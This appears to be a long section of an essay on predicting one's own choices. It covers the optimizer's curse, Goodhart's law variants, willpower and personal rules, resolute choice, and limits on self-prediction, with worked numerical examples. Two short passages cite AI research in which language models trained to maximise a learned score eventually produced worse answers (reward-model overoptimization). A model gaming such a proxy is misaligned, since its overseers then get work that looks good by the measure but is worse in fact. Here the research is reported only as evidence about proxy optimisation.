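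Coutts and Toussaert plan to test 1,000 people, but their registry entry listed no results as of September 2025. The only figures come from a pilot with 58 people and could easily change. When giving a single number, 86 per cent of participants predicted that they would stick to their first choice, but only 59 per cent did. Yet when asked for probabilities, only 24 per cent were certain what they would do, and the group's average estimate of how often they would change their minds was close to correct.

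But of the roughly 16 people who did less work than they had first chosen, half had assigned zero probability to the amount they ended up choosing. According to Heidhues and Kőszegi, people like this risk setting penalties that don't work.

In the pilot, 45 per cent of participants paid to keep extra options and 36 per cent paid to remove some. Those who paid for extra options were more often unsure what they would do, as Kreps's account suggests. But those who paid to remove options nearly always removed ones they had said they would never choose. Present bias can't explain this, because a person with present bias gains nothing from removing an option she won't take. These participants may have wanted to avoid the effort of resisting those options, or to have a shorter list.

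Researchers can't easily tell from a changed decision whether someone gave in to temptation or had a good reason to change her mind. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) studied experiments in which people choose in advance and then again after learning something new. They proved that for a common class of preferences, such choices rule out time consistency only if people always reverse their earlier ranking of some pair of options. Researchers rarely see this, but they can learn more by also measuring how much people would pay for each option.

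A planner who looks back at her own plans has the same difficulty. Suppose she has dropped 52.5 per cent of them. That rate is consistent with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, which would make the savings account worth +2.75, but also with p = 0.40 and q ≈ 0.21, which would make it worth −11.25. To know which applies, she has to remember why she dropped each plan, but someone who gave in to temptation may well remember having had a good reason.

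## Goodhart's law and the choice among predicted futures

A woman who looks back at her abandoned plans sees only plans she chose because they looked better than the alternatives. Choosing this way is enough to make disappointment likely, even if her forecasts are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic on average.

She would like to choose the plan that her later self will value most. She can't observe that value in advance, so she compares forecasts of it. A forecast is therefore a proxy, a measure that stands in for what she cares about. If G is the true value of a plan to her later self and M is her forecast of it, then

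M = G + ξ

where ξ is the error in the forecast.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure like M tends to become a worse guide to its goal when someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of the law in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers per line of code. Such a scheme gives programmers a reason to write long programs, so the number of lines becomes a worse guide to their productivity.

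### Why the best forecast disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. Suppose three plans are all worth 0 and the forecasts have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A person who picks the plan with the highest forecast is picking the one she has most overrated. On average its forecast will be 0.85, so she will be disappointed by that much. With thirty plans, her average disappointment will be about 2. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) suggests that this is why the checkout queue you choose tends to be slower than you expected, and why second dates are less exciting than first ones.

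The disappointment is smaller when one plan is clearly better than the others. If the true values of three plans lie one standard deviation apart, a person picks the best plan 73 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. If the values lie two standard deviations apart, she picks the best plan 92 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.21. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), who had first reported a disappointment of 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case because of an error in their simulation.

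The curse can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose a woman knows that staying in her home town would be worth 5 to her. She also considers ten cities where she has never lived. Each would be worth 3, but her forecasts for them have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the best-looking city will seem worth about 3 + 2 × 1.54 = 6.1. There is an 82 per cent chance that at least one city will look better than home. If one does and she follows the highest forecast, she will move and get 3 instead of 5.

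Her chance of making this mistake would have been 16 per cent if she had considered only one city, and over 99 per cent if she had considered thirty. But if she knew the ten cities well enough for her errors to have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the best would seem worth about 3.8, and she would almost never leave. The unfamiliar cities attract her because she knows so little about what her life there would be like. The same applies to any plan that leads to a future self the planner knows little about, such as joining a monastery or training for an unfamiliar profession.

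In a more extreme example from Arbital, five actions are worth $10 each, with a standard deviation of $2 in their estimates, and five others would lose $20 each, with a standard deviation of $100 in theirs. Someone who picks the highest estimate will choose a losing action about nine times in ten.

The curse also affects the value of a precommitment. If the woman can come home after a month, she loses only a month by choosing the wrong city, but if she sells her house and signs a five-year contract, she is stuck with a plan worth 3. To decide whether to bind herself, she needs to estimate the chance that she will want to drop the plan. If she uses the general rate for plans of that kind, her estimate will be too low, because she chose this plan for looking better than its rivals and so has probably overrated it.

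### Shrinking the forecasts

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with what one knew about such plans beforehand, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the true values of a certain kind of plan are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and the errors in the forecasts are normal with variance σ². The best estimate of a plan's value is then

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) · (M − m)

She should believe a fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the difference between a forecast and the average. This fraction is close to 1 when her errors are small compared with the real differences between plans, and close to 0 when they are large, in which case she should expect an average result whatever she forecast.

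In the example, the cities are all worth the same, so τ² is 0 and she should ignore her forecasts. Suppose instead that their true values have a standard deviation of 1. The fraction is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and a forecast of 6.1 shrinks to 3 + 0.2 × 3.1 = 3.6. She should stay at home unless her forecast for a city is above 13. If the true values have a standard deviation of 2, the fraction is 0.5, the same forecast shrinks to about 4.6, and she should move if her forecast for a city is above 7.

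If all the forecasts are about the same kind of plan and equally reliable, shrinking them lowers her estimate for the top plan but doesn't change the ranking. Shrinking can change her choice when she knows some options better than others, as she does here.

Choosing the city with the highest corrected value does not lead to disappointment on average. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on LessWrong, objected that the corrected values are only new estimates, so choosing the highest would bring the same problem back. But the two sets of estimates are unbiased in different senses. Her original forecasts are unbiased in that, if a city is worth 3, her forecasts for it average 3. The corrected values are unbiased in that the cities she gives the same corrected value have true values that average that figure. She needs the second kind of estimate because, when she chooses,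 she knows the forecast and not the true value.

But this works only if she knows how wrong her self-forecasts tend to be. Suppose the true values and her errors both have a standard deviation of 2, but she thinks her errors have a standard deviation of 1. She will believe four fifths of the difference instead of half, lower the 6.1 to 5.5, and move. Some participants in Coutts and Toussaert's pilot were overconfident in this way. Arbital adds that someone who searches through enough options will tend to find the ones whose uncertainty she has most underestimated.

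She cannot easily estimate σ² from her own history, because she learns how things turned out only for the plans she chose. The curse makes her forecasts for those plans look too optimistic even if her forecasts in general are not. To avoid this bias, she would have to write down forecasts of things that will happen to her whatever she decides, and check them later.

She can estimate m by asking people who have moved to such cities, and she can learn something about τ² from her forecasts. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values as part of the same calculation. Her forecasts vary both because the cities differ and because she makes mistakes, so their variance is about τ² + σ². If that variance is 5 and she knows that σ² is 4, then τ² is about 1. If she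 doesn't know σ², she can't tell from the forecasts alone how much of the variation is real, and even if she does, ten cities give only a rough estimate.

Another reader of the LessWrong post recommended giving the most scrutiny to the option that seems best. Suppose the woman spends a month in the city that looked worth 6.1 and gets a new estimate, no more precise than the first. Since the new error is independent of the old one, the new estimate will be 3 on average. The mean of the two is about 4.6, which is below the 5 she has at home. Imagining the city again wouldn't help, because she would probably repeat her original mistake.

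### Four ways a forecast can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the law. The paper discusses regulators and machine learning rather than people planning their own lives, but each form has a plausible counterpart in self-prediction.

The problem with the ten cities is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes it as the easiest form to handle, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Both claims can be true, because a planner can allow for the noise without being able to remove it.

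Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to circumstances unlike those in which the measure worked. Suppose spending d days a month alone in a cabin is worth 3d − 0.1d² to a man. He has tried every length of stay from one to five days. Over that range, the line 0.7 + 2.4d matches his experience to within 0.2, so he takes it to be correct. He concludes that thirty days a month would be best, worth about 73 to him, and moves in permanently. Thirty days are actually worth 0 to him, and the best choice would have been fifteen, worth 22.5.

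The man oversimplifies a relationship that holds throughout. In other cases, the relationship itself changes at some point. A student who smokes only at parties may know exactly how much she enjoys a cigarette there. If she smokes more, she may reach a point where she needs cigarettes to feel normal, and her experience at parties will be a poor guide to how much she enjoys smoking. *Embedded Agency* argues that such failures are harder to foresee than regressional ones because the change is sharp. Shrinking the forecasts by a fraction learned from ordinary plans wouldn't be enough, because the errors are much larger outside the familiar range.

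In causal Goodhart, a person acts on a relationship and thereby breaks it. For example, a woman's diary shows that she is happiest on evenings when she cooks, so she resolves to cook every evening. But until now she has cooked only when she got home early, and it was getting home early that made her happy. Cooking after a late shift will just make her more tired, so her cooking will no longer predict a happy evening.

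She could also raise the measure without affecting the goal, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. If her forecast depends on how she feels while imagining an event, as Gilbert and Wilson argue, she could play cheerful music and look at holiday photographs while imagining a move to Spain. This would raise her forecast without making life in Spain any better.

*Goodhart’s Law inside the human mind* suggests that people do something similar with feelings. It argues that feeling in control normally tracks how much control a person has, but that people can learn to seek the feeling directly. A slot machine offers a simple, predictable world in which a gambler feels in control while losing control of her money. The essay relies on a review of a book about gamblers and on the author's own experience, so this explanation of gambling is a hypothesis. If it is correct, a planner who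 predicts only how much in control she will feel could favour a plan that leaves her with less control.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals, and a later self can be that agent. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. A precommitment creates a similar situation, because the earlier self decides what to measure and penalise but leaves the later self to decide how to comply.

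A later self can follow a rule and still defeat its purpose. The woman who locked away money for a course might leave it all in the account and pay for her holiday with a credit card. An office worker who must give a friend $100 for every donut might eat muffins instead. If they had broken their rules, they would have incurred a penalty and known that the plan had failed, but the savings balance and the donut count suggest success. When the woman estimated how much the account would help her, she assumed that it would stop her from spending, so she should also have asked how else she would get a holiday.

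### When choosing harder does damage

Choosing among more plans still helps if true values and prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors are equally large for every plan. As the number of plans grows, the chosen plan falls further short of its predicted value on average, but its true value also rises. This happens because, on average, a fixed fraction of a plan's predicted difference from the mean is real, however large that difference is.

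This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose only one plan in a billion is six points better than average, but the planner overrates one plan in a thousand by six points because she has misunderstood it. If a plan looks six points better than average, it is about a million times more likely to be one she has misunderstood than to be that good.

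Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. The paper is about language models trained to maximise a learned score, but two of its theorems apply to anyone who accepts only options whose estimated value is above some threshold. Both assume that errors are independent of true values. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the values, then as the threshold rises, the average value of the accepted options approaches the average of all options, which is what the person would get by choosing at random. If the errors have light enough tails, as normal errors do, and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the average value of the accepted options rises without limit.

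El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In one of their models, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, raising the threshold for choosing an option first improves the average value of the chosen options and then has no effect. If the errors follow a power law, which has a heavier tail, the average value rises and then falls back to 0.5, the value of a random choice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same distinction to general-purpose AI systems.

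Even mild selection can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with such errors, if a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, choosing more strictly than the top 49 per cent of options may be harmful. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and choosing safely from the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. People's predictions of their own feelings are far less accurate than that.

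In these models, strict selection at worst yields an average plan, but it can do much more damage if the size or direction of the errors depends on how good the plan is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built a case in which forecasts are unbiased and have the same variance for every plan, but extreme errors are more common for worse plans. As the threshold rises, the expected value of the chosen plan falls without limit. A person might be in this position if the plans that would ruin her, such as joining a cult, were also the ones she was most likely to misunderstand completely.

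Dependence between forecast error and true value can matter even when the tails are light. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which forecasts are exact for very good and very bad options, but have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 for options of ordinary value, between −1 and 1. An option with an extremely high forecast is then almost certainly an ordinary one with a large forecast error.

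Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when normal values and errors are correlated. Let a be the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors, and c the covariance between them, with both averaging zero. When a person accepts only forecasts above a high threshold m, the expected true value is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

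If c is 0, the fraction is a / (a + b), the shrinkage fraction above. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that values vary more than errors, which guarantees that the fraction is positive and that higher forecasts lead to better results. They call this case benign because the value keeps rising even as the correlation between forecast and value among the accepted options falls towards zero.

Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. If a is 1, b is 9 and c is −2, the fraction is −1/6, so the better a plan looks, the worse it tends to be. For this to happen, someone would have to strongly overrate plans that suit them badly and underrate those that suit them well. A shy man who is convinced that he would thrive in a sales job is making the first of these mistakes. The impact bias doesn't have this effect, because it usually doesn't change how the options rank.

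Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a case with heavy-tailed errors in which the largest errors tend to occur for the least valuable options. In this case, the value of the chosen option falls towards the lowest possible level and, surprisingly, falls faster when the tail of the errors is lighter. This is a single artificial example, but it shows that to predict the damage, a planner has to know which plans she is most wrong about as well as how common large errors are.

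AI training provides some evidence that dependence matters in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which training a language model to increase a learned score eventually made its answers worse. Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available models that give such scores and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They think the earlier result most likely occurred because errors were related to the true quality of the answers.

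### Misjudging how much one will change

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a simulation that involves an error much like projection bias. A program recommends 100 pieces of content to a user, each represented by a number. The user starts with a preference of 0.2, and every item she consumes pulls her preference towards it. After t items, her preference is

(α · 0.2 + the sum of the items so far) / (α + t)

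A smaller α means that the user's preferences change more easily. El-Mhamdi and Hoang set the true α to 5, but chose the program by a measure calculated with an α of 50. Suppose the user has consumed 50 items with an average of 0.4. The measure would put her preference at 0.30, when the true value is 0.38.

The study compared 100,000 versions of the program, which differed in how far they adjusted their recommendations in response to the user's answers. Across these versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, gave a true satisfaction of only 986, when another version would have given 56,539.

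The result is so extreme partly because of how the simulation scores satisfaction. A perfect match between an item and the user's preference scores 100,000, but a gap of 0.1 scores only about 100, so a few near-perfect matches can determine the total. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the example is not compelling evidence about real systems. But a person who chooses her own books, friends or work is in a similar position to the program, because her choices change what she wants. If she underestimates this, the plan that looks best to her may look best only because of that mistake.

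Psychological studies provide little evidence about how heavy the tails of real self-forecasting errors are, because they mostly report average errors and usually use short rating scales. On a nine-point scale, no forecast can be wrong by more than eight points, whether the person has misjudged a football game or a marriage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails arise where choices feed back into what people later want. If so, a planner should be most careful with plans that will change her over many years. Unless she can try a plan that looks extraordinary first, she has good reason to prefer one that looks good and resembles a life she already knows.

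## Rules that work because the agent expects to keep them

Mowshowitz lost weight without locking food away or promising anyone money. He used to stop at a pizza place for garlic knots on his way home from class. One day he asked himself whether he would give up the knots if he could get the full effect of never having eaten them right away. He clearly would, so he walked past, and by his own account he never stopped there for a snack again.

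A snack gives pleasure now, while refusing it brings a small benefit much later, so someone with a present bias tends to eat it. Mowshowitz removed the delay from the comparison by assuming that he would choose the same way on every similar day, then weighing all the snacks against all their effects as if both came at once. He then set a limit for each meal, cut his meals from three a day to two, and tightened or relaxed the rules according to his daily weight.

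He connected the method with timeless decision theory (TDT), a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, only years later. Under TDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. *TDT for Humans*, an essay on using the theory in everyday life, advises committing, whenever you make a decision, to making the same one in all similar situations. Critics ask where an ordinary person would find another agent who reasons like this. Mowshowitz answered that the other agent is you on a different day.

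One commenter replied that this doesn't require TDT. Someone who buys garlic knots every day is following a policy of eating too much, and only has to compare that policy with a better one. Another commenter suspected that the method worked because it made a distant benefit feel concrete.

Comparing policies gives the same advice as TDT, but a dieter who knows the best policy may still prefer to start it tomorrow. TDT adds a reason to start today, because a dieter who decides by the same procedure every day will make the same choice tomorrow as today. That is a strong assumption about a person, and Mowshowitz's success doesn't show that it holds for most people. He credited his unusually strong willpower and liking for rules, and accepted that most diets like his fail.

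### How much today's choice must change the later ones

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower without assuming that a person always decides alike. He starts from hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. For example, suppose a woman values a reward at

value = amount / (1 + 0.5 × days)

If she can have 5 now or 10 in three days, she takes the 5, because the 10 is worth only 10 / 2.5 = 4 to her today. Now suppose she will face this choice four times, ten days apart, and must make all four decisions today.

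| Day of the choice | Value today of taking 5 | Value today of waiting for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Total (before rounding) | 6.60 | 6.70 |

Waiting is now worth slightly more than taking the 5 each time. With three choices instead of four, it would still have been worth less. Monterosso and Ainslie, in *The behavioral economics of will in recovery from addiction*, call this increase in the motivation to wait "choice bundling."

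But she usually can't settle the later choices today. By today's values, the best outcome is to take the 5 now and wait on the other three occasions, which is worth 7.70. The worst is to wait now and give in every time after that, which is worth 5.60. Her situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, gives the example of someone who wants a comfortable retirement. She wants all her future selves to save a little, but her own small contribution today hardly matters whatever they do, so she prefers to spend the money.

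If the woman waits today, she loses 1. Waiting on the three later occasions would gain her 0.50, 0.35 and 0.26, or about 1.10 in total. If waiting today raises her chance of waiting on each later occasion by d, it gains her 1.10 × d, which exceeds her loss only if d is more than about 0.91. She would therefore have to be almost certain to repeat today's choice, whichever it is, on each later occasion. The donut commenter doubted that eating one donut meant eating one every day. A much smaller doubt would be enough to justify giving in here, since even raising the chance of later restraint from 10 to 90 per cent would not make waiting worthwhile.

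The longer the series, the lower d can be. With ten such choices, d has to be above about 0.51, and with a year of them, above about 0.31. This may be why the method suits small daily habits. One commenter used it to floss every night, and pointed out that the situation was almost exactly the same each time.

How far one choice changes a person's expectations depends on how well she knows herself. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is a reliable person, who waits 95 per cent of the time, or an unreliable one, who waits 5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, she should put her chance of waiting next time at about 0.90 if she waits today and about 0.10 if she gives in. If she started out 99 per cent sure that she was reliable, giving in would only lower her estimate from about 0.94 to about 0.81. She could then take the 5 "just this once" and still expect to wait next time. *Willpower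 and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) quotes Ainslie as saying that the current choice matters most to people who have failed often enough to know they have a problem, but not so often that they have given up hope.

Yet if she is already one kind of person or the other, waiting today can't change which kind she is. It could just be good news about her. People do sometimes act to get good news. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky (1984) in which people kept a hand in very cold water. Although this didn't improve anyone's heart, those who believed that tolerating the cold was a sign of a good heart condition kept their hand in longer, and those who believed it was a sign of a bad one took it out sooner.

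A personal rule is a policy that a person sets for herself and keeps because she takes each breach as evidence that she will break it again. Her expectation can itself affect what she does. A dieter who has just broken her diet may expect to break it again tomorrow, see no point in going hungry today, and eat, which helps make her prediction true.

But on day 30, when the series ends, the woman has no later choices to protect, so she takes the 5. If she foresees this on day 20, she has less reason to wait then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier choice, including today's. A rule therefore works only if the series has no known end or the person is unsure what she will do.

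### Choosing in series

Kirby and Guastello (2001) tested whether people wait more readily when they see a choice as one of a series. According to Bénabou and Tirole, the researchers first found a pair of sums for each participant such that the participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by ten more days. They then offered the immediate choice again and truthfully said that they would repeat it in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. Participants could choose differently each time.

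A third of the participants switched to the larger, later sum. When the researchers also suggested that the present choice was the best indication of later choices, 46 per cent switched, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from 33 per cent. When participants had to make one choice for the whole series, 84 per cent switched.

These results fit the example above. Most people preferred to wait every time when one decision covered all the choices, but far fewer waited when they had to rely on themselves to wait again later. Some of the third who switched might have changed their minds even without a series, and telling people that a choice predicts later ones may hint at which answer the researchers want. Still, thinking of the choices as linked seems to help some people wait, and binding the choices together helps many more.

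### Self-reputation

Bénabou and Tirole built a model to explain why a lapse should affect later behaviour at all. They assume that a person learns how strong her will is only while she is resisting a craving, and later forgets how strong the craving was and how she weighed it. She then has to infer the strength of her will from what she did, much as she would judge someone else. If she remembered the craving and her weighing of it exactly, she would learn nothing new from her past actions.

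Suppose a woman is trying not to drink for an evening. Holding out takes 6 units of effort, and it will benefit her by 10 units more than giving in halfway would. In the moment, she divides the effort by her β, which measures her strength of will. If β is 0.8, the effort feels like 7.5 and she holds out. If β is 0.5, the effort feels like 12 and she would normally give in, because the effort seems to exceed the benefit by 2.

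She may hold out anyway, because if she gives in and remembers it, she will conclude that her will is weak and start drinking tomorrow without trying to resist. Suppose trying is worth 3 more to her than not trying, even if she gives in halfway. If she is certain to remember a lapse, she loses 3 by giving in, which is more than the 2 she gains, so she holds out. If she would remember a lapse only half the time, she loses 1.5 on average, so she gives in.

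In the model, if two people have the same β, the one who starts out more confident in her willpower resists temptation more, because she has more confidence to lose. External controls can therefore backfire. A teenager whose parents never let her near a drink can't find out whether she would have refused it. Bénabou and Tirole calculate that such control helps people with little confidence, harms those with a moderate amount, and makes no difference to the very confident. A planner weighing a precommitment should perhaps count this loss of self-knowledge against it.

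A woman who skipped her run in a storm can reasonably blame the storm. The best rule usually allows an exception when keeping it would be unusually hard, but she has to be able to tell later whether the exception was genuine. If any evening can seem stormy in retrospect, she loses little confidence by giving in on an easy day, and the flexible rule stops working. She may do better with a bright-line rule, such as running every day whatever the weather, which leaves no room for excuses but means she has to run in storms.

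The same fear of looking weak to oneself can produce compulsive behaviour. If holding out one evening would take effort worth 11 and still bring only 10, even a calm planner would take the evening off. A person with a β of 0.8 feels the effort as 13.75, but she will still hold out if she expects a lapse to destroy confidence worth more than 3.75 to her. She seems to care too much about the future, but she holds out because she is afraid of caring too little about it. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this fear may also drive misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. In their model, such compulsive behaviour is more likely when confidence is low and excuses are hard to check.

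Some evidence suggests that people know their rules can be too strict. Kivetz and Simonson (2002) asked people which prize they would like if they won a lottery. About a quarter chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over cash worth at least as much, explaining that they would have spent the cash on things like rent. When the prize was credit towards grocery bills, 92 per cent preferred cash. This supports the idea that people sometimes want to commit themselves to enjoying something. It doesn't show that they do so to protect their self-reputation, which no study had tested directly when Bénabou and Tirole wrote.

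### Keeping to a plan one no longer prefers

In these accounts, a dieter refuses the donut because she considers what a lapse would lead to and prefers to refuse. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that a rational agent can also keep to a plan simply because she adopted it, which he called resolute choice. Andreou describes resoluteness as a willingness to follow a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences.

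A resolute agent would get the benefits of a precommitment without its drawbacks. In an earlier example, a man avoided drinking at a party because one drink would lead to five. If he were resolute, he could have one and stop. Andreou suggests that if rational people can be resolute, they need precommitments only to make up for irrational failures of resolve.

The main objection is that commitment seems either redundant or irrational. If, after his first drink, the man still prefers to stop, he didn't need to commit himself. If he would now rather have another, stopping means choosing what he thinks is worse. He can also undo a resolution as easily as he made it. In *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, Ferrero (2006) recalls Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved to quit. Back at the table, he realises that the resolution is now only a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing.

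According to Michael Bratman's theory of planning, people settle some questions in advance because they have too little time and information to think everything through at the moment of action. A woman who has decided to attend a conference, for example, stops considering meetings on the same day and starts thinking about trains. Her plan would be useless if she reconsidered it every hour, so she has reason to keep it until she learns something new. Richard Holton makes a similar point about resolutions, which he describes as intentions people form to withstand desires they expect to have. He argues that it can be rational not to reconsider a resolution, even if reconsidering would have led to a different choice.

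In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) applies this to a modern Ulysses, who decides after work to go straight home although he will pass a bar called the Sirens. He knows that when his friends call him over, he will think it better to join them. But he also has reason to think his judgement will be worse then, with his friends waiting for an answer. If nothing unexpected has happened, he should trust his earlier decision.

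This reasoning doesn't justify every resolution. Verbeek also imagines Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting but has noticed that older boys don't. Mark expects to change too, but he has no reason to believe that his judgement at sixteen will be distorted, so he shouldn't resolve to avoid girls for life. A planner deciding whether to make a resolution therefore has to predict why her preferences will change as well as how.

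Critics also object that a person can't create a reason to do something merely by deciding to do it. John Broome avoids this objection by saying that a decision gives Ulysses no new reason to go home, but requires him either to go home or to give up the decision. Verbeek replies that Ulysses could then give it up. Verbeek also describes a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter if it lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. She could just as well have assigned heads to Jane, but once the coin lands tails, fairness requires her to give Jane the treat, so her decision does seem to have created a reason.

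Govert den Hartogh compares the earlier self to a doctor, whose orders a patient follows because the doctor is better placed to judge. The comparison fits temptation better than it fits the coin toss, since the mother knew no more before the toss than after it. It also limits when an agent should keep a resolution. A patient should stop taking a medicine if she develops an allergy the doctor didn't know about, and Ulysses should go into the bar if he sees that it is on fire and his friends need help.

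According to Ferrero, a decision, unlike a precommitment, adds no penalty and removes no option. A person normally carries out a decision because the reasons for it still hold and she remembers having thought them through. That explains why people still follow most of their plans the next day, but it is less help to Sartre's gambler, who finds his old reasons unconvincing at the table. The arguments for resolute choice, if they succeed, show that keeping a resolution can be rational, but not that a particular person will keep it. Someone deciding whether she also needs a precommitment has to predict whether she will keep her resolution without one.

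### Keeping records, or deciding only for today

Someone replying to the donut commenter recommended keeping records. This person argued that people are already predictable in ways they haven't noticed, so following TDT is only partly a matter of deciding to become predictable. From their own records, they had learned how little they could sustainably eat, and that fixed rules worked better than "good judgment".

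In Bénabou and Tirole's model, keeping records strengthens a rule by making lapses harder to forget. They quote Ainslie as saying that behaviour therapists regularly see impulsive behaviour decrease when patients write it down. But patients keep these records themselves, and may stop after a bad week to avoid facing their lapses.

A record can't settle which days count as similar. *TDT for Humans* warns that people will redraw the boundary to escape an earlier commitment, for example by deciding that a birthday donut doesn't count. It adds that people want different things in different moods, and that each choice can change what they want. The essay therefore proposes a weaker rule of acting as if each decision brought a tenth of the value of making it indefinitely. If waiting today raised the woman's chance of waiting later by 0.10, she would gain 0.11 over the other three choices but still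 lose 1 by waiting. A tenth may be a good estimate of how quickly habits form, but it is far too little to make waiting worthwhile in that example.

A reader of the essay pointed out that treating every action as a verdict on the kind of person you are can be crushing. Someone who misses one gym visit may conclude that she will never go again, and that belief makes going harder. The reader preferred to say that going today makes later visits more likely.

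Another reply to the donut commenter avoided promises about the future. Its author calculated that eating a 180-calorie donut on each of 250 working days would add about 13 pounds in a year, which conflicted with a goal of losing 10. The calculation assumed the same choice would be repeated in similar circumstances only to show how large the effect would be, and the decision applied only to that morning.

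This can work even if today's choice doesn't influence tomorrow's. If every donut adds the same weight, comparing 250 donuts with 13 pounds gives the same answer as comparing one donut with a twentieth of a pound. The larger numbers are easier to judge, as long as the dieter also counts the pleasure of all 250 donuts. She still has to give the later weight gain its full value today, which hyperbolic discounting makes difficult.

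Deciding one day at a time also left this commenter free to experiment. The original commenter had worried that refusing a donut might lead to eating twice as much later. This commenter found the opposite, usually eating 200 to 300 more calories over the rest of the day after having a donut. Eating donuts on some mornings also brought on cravings, until the commenter was eating them every morning. If refusing had led to larger meals, the commenter would have gone back to eating donuts.

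## Logical limits on predicting one's own choice

An agent may know exactly what it wants and still be unable to predict what it will choose. For example, suppose a courier with twelve parcels to deliver cares only about driving the shortest distance. She knows her utility function perfectly and has a table of all the distances. But there are 479,001,600 possible delivery orders, and she doesn't know which one she will follow until she has compared them.

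To predict her route with certainty, a courier who wants to take the shortest one would have to calculate which it is. When she finished, she would have made her choice, and there would be nothing left to predict. She can still make partial forecasts, such as that she won't cross the river six times, and a dispatcher with a faster computer could know her route before she does. She has all the facts but hasn't yet worked out what follows from them, which is called logical uncertainty. People who misjudge their future hunger or gym visits have a different problem, because they have too little evidence about themselves or use it badly.

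A fast enough computer would solve the courier's problem. But some agents can't predict themselves correctly however much computing power they have.

### An agent that defies the forecast

Imagine a program, P, that is meant to predict whether any given agent will go left or right. It takes a full description of the agent and outputs "left" or "right". Now build an agent, A, that follows three instructions:

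1. Give P a full description of A.
2. Wait for P's output.
3. Go the other way.

A goes right if P outputs "left" and left if P outputs "right". If P never outputs anything, A never moves, and P has made no prediction. P therefore fails in every case, and the same construction works against any other program. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after a method Georg Cantor used in 1891 to compare infinite sets.

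A can follow the first instruction, even though a description of A has to include that instruction, because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain a copy of its own code. P can't solve the problem by simulating A, because the simulated A would run P, which would simulate A again, and so on forever.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the same difficulty in a game called Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that make no random choices and know each other's code. If the second foresees that the first will play heads, the second will play tails. But if the first foresees that, it will play tails as well, so they can't both predict each other correctly.

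No program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A player with a device that could do this would be able to predict any ordinary program, but still could not, in general, predict another player with the same device.

The argument depends on A doing the opposite of what P outputs. An agent that goes left whatever P outputs is easy to predict, and so is one that always does what P outputs, although P then causes the choice it predicts. Someone else can predict even A, provided A never sees the forecast. For example, a friend who knows that P will output "left" can predict that A will go right.

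The diagonal argument doesn't stop the office worker from predicting that she will eat a donut tomorrow, because it would apply only if she reacted to any such forecast by doing the opposite.

### Forecasts that stay true

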